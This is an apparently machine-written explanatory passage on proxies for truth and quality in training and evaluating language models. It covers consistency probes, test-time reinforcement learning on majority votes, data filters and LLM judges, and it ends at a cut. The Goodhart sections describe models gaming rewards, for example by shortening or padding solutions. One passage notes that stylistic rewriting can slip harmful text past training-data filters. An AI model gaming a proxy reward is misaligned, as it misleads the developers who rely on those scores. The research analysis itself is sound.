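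Pair A is indeed twice as likely to be true before anyone reports, and Bovens and Hartmann show that this matters. If two pairs of claims start out equally likely to be true, the pair that is more coherent on every measure they knew of is also more likely to be true after the reports. This does not hold for sets of three claims. They describe two such sets, each with a 5% chance of being entirely true before the reports. At a reliability of 0.9, the second set is more likely to be true after the reports (65% to 61%), while at 0.5 the first is (17% to 15%). When witnesses are reliable, the main danger is that one claim is false, because several errors at once are very unlikely. When they are less reliable, the chance that two or three claims are false matters much more, so a different set can be more likely to be true.

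Olsson's proof uses two witnesses who make the same claim. Each witness has a probability *r* of being perfectly reliable, and otherwise makes the claim at random, with a probability equal to the claim's own starting probability *h*. After both witnesses have made the claim, its probability is

$$\frac{(h + r(1-h))^2}{h + r^2(1-h)}.$$

If *r* is 50%, a claim that starts at 10% ends up at 93%, while one that starts at 30% ends up at only 89%. The more surprising claim ends up more probable because two witnesses are unlikely to hit on it by chance, so their agreement suggests that they are reliable. If *r* is 20%, the order reverses, and the claim that starts at 10% ends up at 58%, while the other ends up at 59%. Because both witnesses say the same thing, a coherence measure can depend only on the starting probability. Whichever claim it ranks higher, the ranking is wrong for one of these values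 of *r*.

Coherent testimony can still be strong evidence, but its strength depends on how reliable the witnesses are, which is usually what the user is trying to find out. The results also assume that the witnesses are independent, whereas reports from a single source may fit together only because they share the same mistake.

### Looking for consistency inside a model

AI researchers have nevertheless used consistency to look for what a language model treats as true, without giving it any correct answers. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. It works as follows:

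1. Turn each yes/no question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no".
2. Record the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) for each statement. Subtract the average for all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and do the same for the "no" statements. This is meant to remove the effect of the words "yes" and "no" themselves.
3. Train a linear probe to turn the activations into a probability that the statement is true. If *p*⁺ is its probability for the "yes" statement and *p*⁻ its probability for the "no" statement, training minimizes

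$$\bigl(p^+ - (1-p^-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The second term rewards confidence, which stops the probe from assigning every statement a probability of 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 gets a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 to both gets 0.25.

Truth satisfies this formula, but so does any other feature that one statement has and its opposite lacks. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that this is a problem in practice. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues recount in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that the method could end up labelling statements by whether they matched the opinion of a character in the prompt. A probe that tracks such an opinion perfectly gets a loss of zero, even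 if the character is wrong half the time. The flip described in the second section is also possible, because reversing every answer of a confident, consistent probe leaves its loss unchanged.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for consistency across a whole set of items. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for labels that a language model can predict from one another. If all the labels mark the same property, such as whether a piece of arithmetic is correct, the model should be able to predict each label from the others.

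The method gives each set of labels the score

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \Pr(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled items}) - I,$$

where *y*ᵢ is the label for item *x*ᵢ, *I* is the number of logical contradictions and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. Without the penalty for contradictions, labelling every item "true" could score well, since each label would be easy to predict. The logical rules are simple. For example, two different answers to the same sum can't both be true.

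There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method improves one set step by step:

1. Label a few items at random. Wen and colleagues found that about eight often worked well.
2. Pick an item and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the other labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels for the two items involved and choose the one with the highest score.
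4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If the score falls by *d*, keep the change anyway with probability *e*^(−*d*/*T*). The number *T* shrinks over time, so the search can escape from a poor start but becomes more selective later.

Researchers can then fine-tune the model (train it further) on its own labels. With Llama 3 models, Wen and colleagues found that this matched training on correct labels for two tasks: checking solutions to school maths problems and spotting common misconceptions. On a third task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two AI responses, it did better than training on crowd workers' labels. They at first thought the results were too good to be true, so they ran the method again on a file with the labels removed, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code.

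The method can also bring out abilities that people lack. When asked which of two blog posts a man had written, the model reached 80% accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while people were right only about 60% of the time. In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

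They also designed a task on which the method should fail. The user likes poems about the sun, so the better poem in each pair is the one that mentions the sun. The model is told only to pick the better poem. As expected, the method did no better than guessing. Labels based on the sun would be coherent, but so would labels based on rhyme or length, and nothing in the unlabelled poems shows which the user has in mind. The method can find a criterion that comes readily to the model, but it will be the right one only if the user's criterion does too.

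### Three stress tests

Canavan and colleagues argue that researchers have usually tested such methods on data that make the problem too easy. They built datasets with three difficulties that real tasks often have: features that stand out more than truth, unbalanced training data, and questions with no definite answer.

Canavan and colleagues compared contrast-consistent search with several other methods. One uses the main direction in which the activations for opposite statements differ (the first principal component). Another, bootstrapped prompting, repeatedly shows the model its own earlier labels as examples. Earlier work had found these labels about as accurate as those from internal coherence maximization, which Canavan and colleagues didn't test directly because it takes much more compute. They also tried easy-to-hard training, in which a probe learns from correct answers to an easy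 task, such as which of two numbers is larger, and then judges a harder one. All the methods used Llama 3.1, with either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters.

Canavan and colleagues used correct answers to make two choices about the unsupervised probes that a user without labels couldn't make. A probe can separate true statements from false ones without showing which group is which, so they chose whichever direction performed better. This means a probe that ranked true statements above false ones only 30% of the time would count as succeeding 70% of the time. They also chose which layer of the model to read by how well contrast-consistent search performed there on the ordinary maths problems. The probes' results are therefore likely to be better than a user could expect in practice.

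**Features that stand out more than truth can lower accuracy.** In one test, the task was to judge which of two solutions to a maths problem was more correct. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence to each prompt in which a professor gave the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. The professor's title is the kind of credential Goldman discusses, but here it carried no information. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy when the added feature was extra punctuation, and within two when it was a change of tense.

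A person might reasonably give some weight to a professor's opinion, since professors are usually right about school maths. But if someone used these methods to find out what the model can work out on its own, the labels would partly reflect the professor's opinion, and the person couldn't tell that from the labels.

The methods' answers also tended not to depend on which feature the prompt asked about. In one dataset, political statements were either left-wing or not, and either correct or not. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions combined many principal components. In another dataset, when the prompt asked whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched toxicity at least about as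 well as explicitness.

**Unbalanced training data.** Someone who wants to detect malicious code will usually have many harmless examples and few or no malicious ones. Contrast-consistent search could have trouble with such data. If every solution in the training data is correct, every statement that calls a solution true is right and every statement that calls one false is wrong. The two averages that the method subtracts should then remove the difference between right and wrong along with the difference between the words "true" and "false".

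The results only partly matched this prediction. When all the maths solutions in the training data were correct, contrast-consistent search and the principal component method did much worse than with balanced data. The same reasoning implies that they should also do worse when all the solutions are wrong, but they did at least as well as with balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising.

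Another test measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen malicious sequence of computer commands as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 50%. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, almost no method scored above 75%. The exception was easy-to-hard training, which doesn't use these examples. It scored 87% with the larger model but only 67% with the smaller one.

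Even these scores may be too high, because a method could have picked up on who wrote the commands as well as what the commands did. A weaker AI model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences, but none in the malicious sequences.

**Questions with no definite answer.** The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones and middling scores to opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

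$$\frac{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2},$$

where *G* stands for the scores on maths, *P* for the scores on political opinions, Var for the variance (how widely the scores spread) and *μ* for the average. The result is close to 100% if the maths scores spread widely and the political scores stay near the maths average. It is 50% if the two sets of scores look the same.

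Every method that used no correct labels for this task scored below 60% on it, including some that separated correct maths solutions from wrong ones well. Bootstrapped prompting, for example, did well on the maths but was about as confident about politics. High confidence from such a method is therefore poor evidence that a question has a definite answer, let alone that the model has learned it. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of maths and politics was artificial, and some methods, including contrast-consistent search, were partly just separating the two subjects.

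Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. They trained a probe on contrast-consistent search and an easy labelled task at the same time, hoping the labels would rule out irrelevant features. They also combined the predictions of 128 or 256 probes, in case at least some of them tracked the truth. Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable across the three difficulties. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people use these methods when they have no correct answers to check the results against.

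## What happens when a model is trained on a proxy?

A proxy that tracks quality accurately before training can stop doing so once training rewards a model for scoring well on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975, after central banks had targeted monetary measures that seemed to track inflation and the relationship had broken down. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out that training makes a measure the target by definition, because it means adjusting a model to improve a number.

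### How optimisation breaks a proxy

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a model that can answer a prompt in three ways. The reward mixes the answer's quality with an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. The third answer has far more of this feature than the others.

| | Share before training | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
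| First answer | 49% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Second answer | 49% | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Third answer | 2% | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Before training, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.88, because the third answer is too rare to affect it much. Anyone who checked the reward on a sample of answers would think it was an excellent proxy.

Reinforcement learning makes answers with high rewards more common. In the standard theory, training ultimately multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. 1/*β* measures how strongly training favors high-reward answers.

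| Strength of training (1/*β*) | Share of third answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Gentle training raises quality because it mainly replaces the second answer with the first. Strong training makes the worst answer the most common. The average reward rises throughout, so someone who watches only the reward won't notice the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar decline in experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. When they optimised against an imperfect reward model (a model that predicts which outputs people prefer), performance under a better reward model could eventually fall.

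*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, all of which have already appeared in some form:

- Regressional: the proxy is imperfect, so whatever scores highest probably got there partly by luck. An adviser who tops the agreement ranking after ten questions is probably less accurate than the score suggests.
- Extremal: strong optimisation reaches unusual cases in which the proxy no longer tracks quality, like the third answer above.
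- Causal: raising the proxy doesn't raise quality, because it isn't what causes quality. The 80% adviser in the first section could raise its agreement with the majority by copying the 60% adviser, and became less accurate.
- Adversarial: someone with other goals exploits the proxy, as a cartel does.

Optimising a proxy doesn't always do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the proxy and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such gaps are common enough, most of the highest-scoring cases are ones that the proxy gets badly wrong. The authors call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful.

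*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports what looks like the weak form in a model trained for legal reasoning. The proxy rewarded surface features of the model's answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations, while the true reward stayed close to zero.

### Learning from one's own majority vote

Reinforcement learning on maths problems normally requires the correct answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced them with the model's own majority vote. (Peer prediction scores and the labels from internal coherence maximization, both covered earlier, are other substitutes.) The method's full name is test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the very questions that it will face in the test, without seeing their answers. One update works like this:

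1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which means that training treats it as if it were true.
3. The program keeps 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The update makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

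For the last step, *SelectTTRL* (2026) gives the usual formula. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, a solution with reward *r* gets the weight

$$A = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where *r̄* is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation.

Suppose 45% of the solutions give the same wrong answer, 35% give the right one and 20% give various other wrong answers. The most common answer, which is wrong, becomes the pseudo-label. Solutions that give it get a weight of +1.11 and all the others get −0.90, so the update discourages the right answer as much as the remaining wrong ones. If each update doubles the odds of the most common answer, its share grows from 45% to 62% after one update and 96% after five. The right answer's share shrinks from 35% to 24% and then to 2%.

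On a harder question, the wrong answers might be scattered. Suppose the most common wrong answer makes up only 12% of the solutions, the right answer makes up 10%, and the other 78% are wrong in many different ways. The pseudo-label is wrong again, but 78% of the rewards are correct, because wrong answers that don't match the pseudo-label still get a reward of zero, as they should.

Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why their method works on hard questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students. At the start of training, the pseudo-label was right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The most common answer made up 16.6% of all answers.

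The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds because a rule that never rewarded any answer would score nearly as well. Such a rule would be correct 90% of the time in the example with scattered answers, where every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. It would have been correct about 87% of the time on the AIME problems, since the untrained model was right only 12.9% of the time. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the rewards in a similar training run on easier problems. Late in training, about 94% of the rewards were correct, but 82% of the mistakes were rewards for wrong answers, which make the model more likely to give those answers again.

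Scattered answers may also help because, when no answer is far ahead, the leading answer is likely to change the next time the model writes solutions. The updates are then less likely to keep pushing the model towards the same mistake.

Whatever the explanation, the reported gains were large. Here is the share of single answers that were right before and after training, for three of the models that Zuo and colleagues tested:

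| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC (easier competition) | MATH-500 | GPQA (hard science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Trained models also did better on benchmarks they hadn't trained on. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, they scored almost as well as models trained on the correct answers to the same problems. Single answers from a trained model were also more accurate than the original model's majority vote, in one case by over 20 points, so the training did more than teach the model to give its most common answer every time.

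Part of the gain may come from learning to present answers properly. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier research that attributes the early gains from such training to learning the correct output format. Zuo and colleagues' results fit this idea. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, one model's average solution shrank from 2,339 tokens (word fragments) to 624. The model gained 45 points on that level but only 17 on the hardest.

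### When the majority is wrong

Majority answers are least reliable on hard questions, where people would most like such a method to help. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty.

He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer to a question never changes and every update increases its share, that share approaches 100%. Training then amplifies whichever answer the model gave most often at the start, even if that answer is wrong.

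They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 maths problems, once with rewards for matching its own majority answer and once with rewards for matching the correct answer. At first, the majority rewards worked as well or better. Later, the model trained on them agreed with its own majority more and more, while its accuracy fell. He et al. tried many training settings, and nearly all eventually led to a decline. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 updates.

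Over 600 updates, training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, but training on 512 or more did. When He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which nearly every majority answer was wrong, it still improved on two other benchmarks. Their explanation is that a small training set changes the model only locally. Becoming more decisive can then help on other questions if the model's preferred answers to them are right. This helps explain Zuo and colleagues' good results from small benchmarks, but it gives little reason to expect the same from large-scale training.

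A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse at many individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training. Overall, 21.6% of the problems were ones the model could initially solve but then got worse at, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Llama 3.2 3B got worse at 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, even though its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

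The comparison between 21.6% and 0.7% makes the method look worse than it is. Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 rose from 52.9% to 89.1%, yet Lin and colleagues count only 0.4% of the benchmark's problems as learned. Their count excludes problems that the model already solved some of the time, which account for most of the improvement. A user who wants reliable answers would still value that improvement.

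Lin and colleagues also looked at when the right answers disappeared. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama 3.2 3B ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the last third. Problems that got worse rarely recovered. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the right answer can still win, the "extinction window".

They propose watching the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one update to the next. It tends to rise while answers compete and fall once one of them dominates, before accuracy visibly drops. Calculating it requires no ground-truth labels. But the flip rate also falls when the model settles on correct answers, so a drop alone can't show whether the majority answers are right.

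Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, explain why more samples can't solve this problem. A majority label can be wrong for two reasons. The model may prefer the right answer overall but happen to give a wrong one more often in this sample, or it may prefer a wrong answer overall. For questions with two possible answers, if the model is right with probability *ρ* and writes *m* solutions, the probability that the sampled majority differs from the model's overall preference is at most

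$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

If *ρ* is 60%, the limit is 27% for 65 solutions and 0.15% for 325. If *ρ* is 40%, the same limits apply, but the model's most likely answer is wrong, so with 325 solutions the pseudo-label is wrong at least 99.85% of the time. Condorcet's theorem, including its reversal when voters do worse than chance, applies here again with the model's solutions as the voters.

A strong majority for the wrong answer looks just like one for the right answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong overall preference generally can't be identified without outside supervision, which is the same obstacle described in the second section.

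### What outside information does a remedy add?

Researchers have proposed many improvements to training on majority votes, and the main difference between them is whether they bring in any information from outside the model. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most methods of this kind still depend on how often the model gives each answer. Here are four examples:

| Remedy | Outside information |
|---|---|
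| Lin and colleagues: smaller rewards while votes are unstable, small rewards for popular minority answers | None |
| Wang and colleagues: more cautious updates when the vote is split | None |
| Liao and colleagues: extra votes for solutions that pass a check by computer code | The results of calculations |
| Shen and colleagues: a checking model trained on other questions | Correct answers to those questions |

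Remedies that use no outside information can still help. Lin and colleagues' method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 15.6% to 24.1%. With Llama 3.2 3B, it cut the share of problems on which the model got worse, from 60.2% to 28.0%. Wang and colleagues' method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

These methods can't distinguish a right minority answer from a wrong one. Lin and colleagues give a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes while the votes are still unstable. In the 45% and 35% example, this reward helps the model keep producing the right answer for longer. But if the 45% answer were right, the same reward would help the model keep producing the wrong one.

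The same limit applies to methods that use the model's own outputs in more detail. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reducing dozens of solutions to one label throws away useful information, because minority answers are sometimes right. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adds the model's confidence in each token, which is high when a few possible next tokens have most of the probability. These signals can separate low-confidence answers from high-confidence ones, but a high-confidence answer may still be false.

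Liao and colleagues add a check that involves running code. A second language model turns each solution into a short Python program, and the solution passes if the program's output matches the solution's answer. Solutions that pass get more votes. Suppose each gets five votes instead of one, and that 80% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones pass. If 35 of 100 solutions are right and 45 share the most common wrong answer, the right answer gets 147 votes and that wrong answer gets 81, so the right answer becomes the pseudo-label.

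The computer can check a solution's calculations only for errors, not for whether they answer the question. If a solution is based on a misreading of the question and the program repeats that misreading, the wrong answer passes. In the example, if 80% of the solutions with the leading wrong answer passed, that answer would win by 189 votes to 147.

In the experiments, the check helped most on hard problems. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.8% to 20.8%. On MATH-500 the gain was only 1.6 points, less than the typical variation between runs.

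Shen and colleagues use correct answers only for questions outside the model's training set. They train a checking model to recognise right and wrong solutions, with extra weight on cases where the majority answer is wrong or a minority answer is right. The checker then judges the most common answer to each new question. If it rejects that answer, it judges the second most common. If it rejects both, the model learns nothing from the question.

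On one set of 92,160 solutions, this reduced wrong rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. Rewards for wrong answers fell by 73%, although more right answers went unrewarded. Accuracy after training was higher than with majority rewards in all nine comparisons, but the gains varied widely, and the smallest was less than one point.

Part of the benefit came from the correct answers. In one test, a checker accepted 52% of the wrong answers before its training and 18% afterwards. The checker's ability also mattered. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on the 2024 AIME, its accuracy rose from 20.2% to 21.5% with a checker of the same size, and to 24.8% with a checker of 4 billion parameters. A user without a stronger model to act as the checker should therefore expect a smaller gain.

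He and his colleagues prefer checks that don't depend on a language model, such as running code or checking mathematical proofs with a program. These checks remain just as reliable as the model improves. In their experiment, however, the model judged its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles. This worked much better than a reward based on confidence, because checking such a puzzle is far easier than solving it. But the small base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

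### Rewarding confidence

A developer can reward the model for being sure of a single solution instead of asking for many solutions and counting votes. He et al. compared four such rewards with majority voting, and they failed in different ways.

The simplest proxy is the probability that the model assigns to its whole solution, which is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. This favours short solutions. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token solution has a probability of 35%, and a 100-token solution less than 0.003%. As a result, the model learned to write solutions that were too short. He and colleagues expect that adjusting for length would reduce this problem.

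Two other rewards use entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. Averaging it over the solution removes the advantage of brevity but rewards repetition, because repetitive text is easy to predict. The model padded its solutions with repeated text.

The fourth reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal. Self-certainty and majority voting held up better, declining gradually rather than collapsing during a single pass through the training problems. Majority voting depends only on final answers, so the model can't raise this reward just by changing how predictable its wording is.

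All these rewards strengthen what the model already prefers. He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using an entropy reward. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in the answer it had started with. It switched from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

### Filtering text for quality

Proxies also shape models before this training begins, because developers often use them to choose the web text that language models first learn from. There is far more text than anyone could read, so developers train a classifier to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web pages, score every page with it and keep the highest-scoring ones. This is optimisation by selection, and a stricter filter depends more on how well the highest scores track quality.

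Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*, studied what such filters select. An ideal classifier gives a document *x* the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where the two probabilities say how common such a document is in the good set and on the web. Suppose one kind of text makes up 20% of the good set and 20% of the web, while another makes up 2% of the good set and 0.1% of the web. The first kind scores 0.50 and the second 0.95. So a strict filter keeps the second kind, although the first is ten times as common in the good set. The filter favours text that is unlike the rest of the web, which isn't the same as text that resembles the good set.

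Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on text from filters of varying strictness, using five good sets. With four of them, stricter filters generally improved accuracy on school science questions. But with two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text were worse at predicting the good documents themselves than a model trained on unfiltered text. Nait Saada and colleagues suggest that filtering helps because the documents in the good set that least resemble the web are also the most useful for such tests.

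In another experiment, a model trained on filtered text scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained directly on a large "high-quality" set. The larger set was itself the top 20% of web text according to an earlier filter, so the result shows that filtering a second time helped. It is weaker evidence about whether filtered web text can beat carefully collected documents.

To test whether the scores measure quality, Nait Saada and colleagues defined clean text as better than dirty text if training on the clean text makes a model better at predicting even the dirty text. They made some text dirty by scrambling the words in some documents. Less scrambled text mostly passed this test, but text with higher filter scores did not. They conclude that these filters are useful mainly because they remove bad text, and that the scores mostly reflect style, subject and similarity to the benchmarks.

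Style alone can change a filter's decision. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They scored both versions with three filters meant to find educational text. All three gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average, and 5–7% of the pages, depending on the filter, went from rejected to accepted. Some of the increase may be deserved, because a rewrite can make a page clearer, but Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people could use the same method to get harmful material into training data.

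These filters also approximate another proxy, a large language model's ratings of educational value. The language model scores a sample of pages, and a small classifier is trained to predict those scores. In a study by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, human raters applied the same criteria to 100 pages, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's on a scale from 0 to 5. The study used pages whose filter scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

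Filters can also reject good text because its style is unusual. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that they may remove high-quality writing in dialect and colloquial language.

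## How do proxies mislead when they measure performance?

Even when nobody trains a model on a proxy, it can mislead developers who use it to measure how good a model is, because a measurement can be precise, repeatable and wrong. Psychologists therefore distinguish a test's reliability, which is whether it gives the same result when repeated, from its validity, which is whether it measures what its user wants to know. Repeating a test can show that it is reliable, but not that it is valid.

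Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, analysed 183 experiments in which the website Upworthy tried different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. GPT-4o mini rated each headline five times for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The ratings were very reliable, since about 93% of the variation in the rating gaps between headlines was real rather than chance. But those gaps explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. Schultzberg deliberately chose this mismatch between clarity and clicks, and a headline that hides the point may well attract more clicks than a clear one. Still, an editor who used these ratings to predict clicks could not find out how poorly they did so by repeating them.

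### An answer key made by majority vote

Suppose a company wants to test models on yes/no questions but doesn't have the correct answers. It asks a panel, uses the majority vote as the answer key, and scores each model by how often the model matches the key. The key is right on 80% of the questions.

A perfect model scores only 80%, because it loses a point wherever the key is wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time, and errs independently of the key, matches it when both are right and when both are wrong:

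$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%.$$

A model that copies the key scores 100%, although it is right only 80% of the time.

If *p* is the model's accuracy, *k* is the key's accuracy and *w* is the share of questions that both get wrong, then

$$\text{score} = p + k - 1 + 2w.$$

So for a given accuracy, each percentage point of shared error adds two points to the score. Here is what the formula gives for several models:

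| Model | True accuracy | Wrong together with the key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Errs independently | 90% | 2% | 74% |
| Errs independently | 80% | 4% | 68% |
| Repeats half of the key's errors | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Repeats all of the key's errors and adds its own | 70% | 20% | 90% |
| Copies the key | 80% | 20% | 100% |

If every model errs independently of the key, a model's score is 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which ranks the models correctly but shrinks the gaps between them. The ranking becomes unreliable when some models share more of the key's errors than others do. A model can score above the perfect model's 80% only if more than half of its errors are on questions that the key also gets wrong. The company can't use this threshold to detect shared errors, though, because it doesn't know that a perfect model would score 80%.

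Progress can also look like decline. If a model learns the right answer to a question that the key gets wrong, its score falls.

Shared errors are likely when the answer key comes from models similar to those being tested, such as Kohli's panel of nine LLM judges. *ReasonerRank* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) ranks language models without known correct answers, partly by building a consensus answer from the models that seem most reliable, and reports better results than majority voting. A consensus of strong models may well be right more often than a vote of all models, but it still favours any model that shares the strong models' mistakes.

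### Judges that agree with one another

Developers often defend an LLM judge by showing that other judges give the same verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested how much this agreement proves. It compared three LLM judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. All five assessed the same 5,003 text-criterion pairs, which people had already rated.

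Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts near misses as partial agreement. On HelpSteer2, a collection of rated AI replies, one of the decision models and the three LLM judges agreed with one another at 0.66 on average, but with the human ratings at only 0.31. The judges agreed more with one another than with people on all seven datasets that used graded scales.

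This gap doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, because, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out, it could also come from noisy human ratings or from a shared tendency to mark more harshly than people do. Their evidence on individual mistakes is stronger, although it still treats the human ratings as correct. They looked at the verdicts that a decision model called Jev got wrong with the most confidence. The LLM judges gave the same answer as Jev in 96.0% of these cases, compared with the 50.3% that independent errors would produce. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. A developer who used an LLM to check Jev's confident verdicts would therefore have caught almost none of these errors.

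### One judge that agrees with itself

Some developers borrow statistics from educational testing, which need neither a second judge nor correct answers. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined one called KR-20. In an exam, KR-20 is high when students who get one question right also tend to get the others right. For a judge that marks answers against a checklist, the same calculation asks whether answers that satisfy one point on the list tend to satisfy the rest. With *K* points whose marks have an average correlation of *ρ̄*, a standardised version of it is

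$$\frac{K\bar\rho}{1 + (K-1)\bar\rho}.$$

Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten points each. Zhu built the answers from known statements, so the correct marks were certain. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the model got 4.72% of the marks wrong, almost always by crediting a point the answer didn't contain. The reliability coefficient KR-20 was 0.522 for the model's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a model that made no mistakes would have received almost the same middling figure.

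KR-20 mostly reflects how much the answers differ in quality. If all the answers are about equally good, an answer that satisfies one point is no more likely to satisfy the others, and KR-20 is close to zero however accurate the judge is. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers more varied in quality. A judge that got 20% of marks wrong could even have a slightly higher KR-20 (0.457) than one that got 10% wrong (0.451), because it marked a more varied set of answers.

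Repeated mistakes can also raise KR-20. Claude's errors clustered in particular questions and answers, and KR-20 was 0.522. It would have averaged 0.470 if the errors had been scattered at random. A judge that wrongly accepts several points in the same answer looks consistent, which raises KR-20. The experiment used one judge and 13 usable questions, but the argument doesn't depend on which model is the judge. Zhu found one published paper that treated models as unfit to judge if a related reliability figure fell below 0.7.

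### A judge that treats two systems differently

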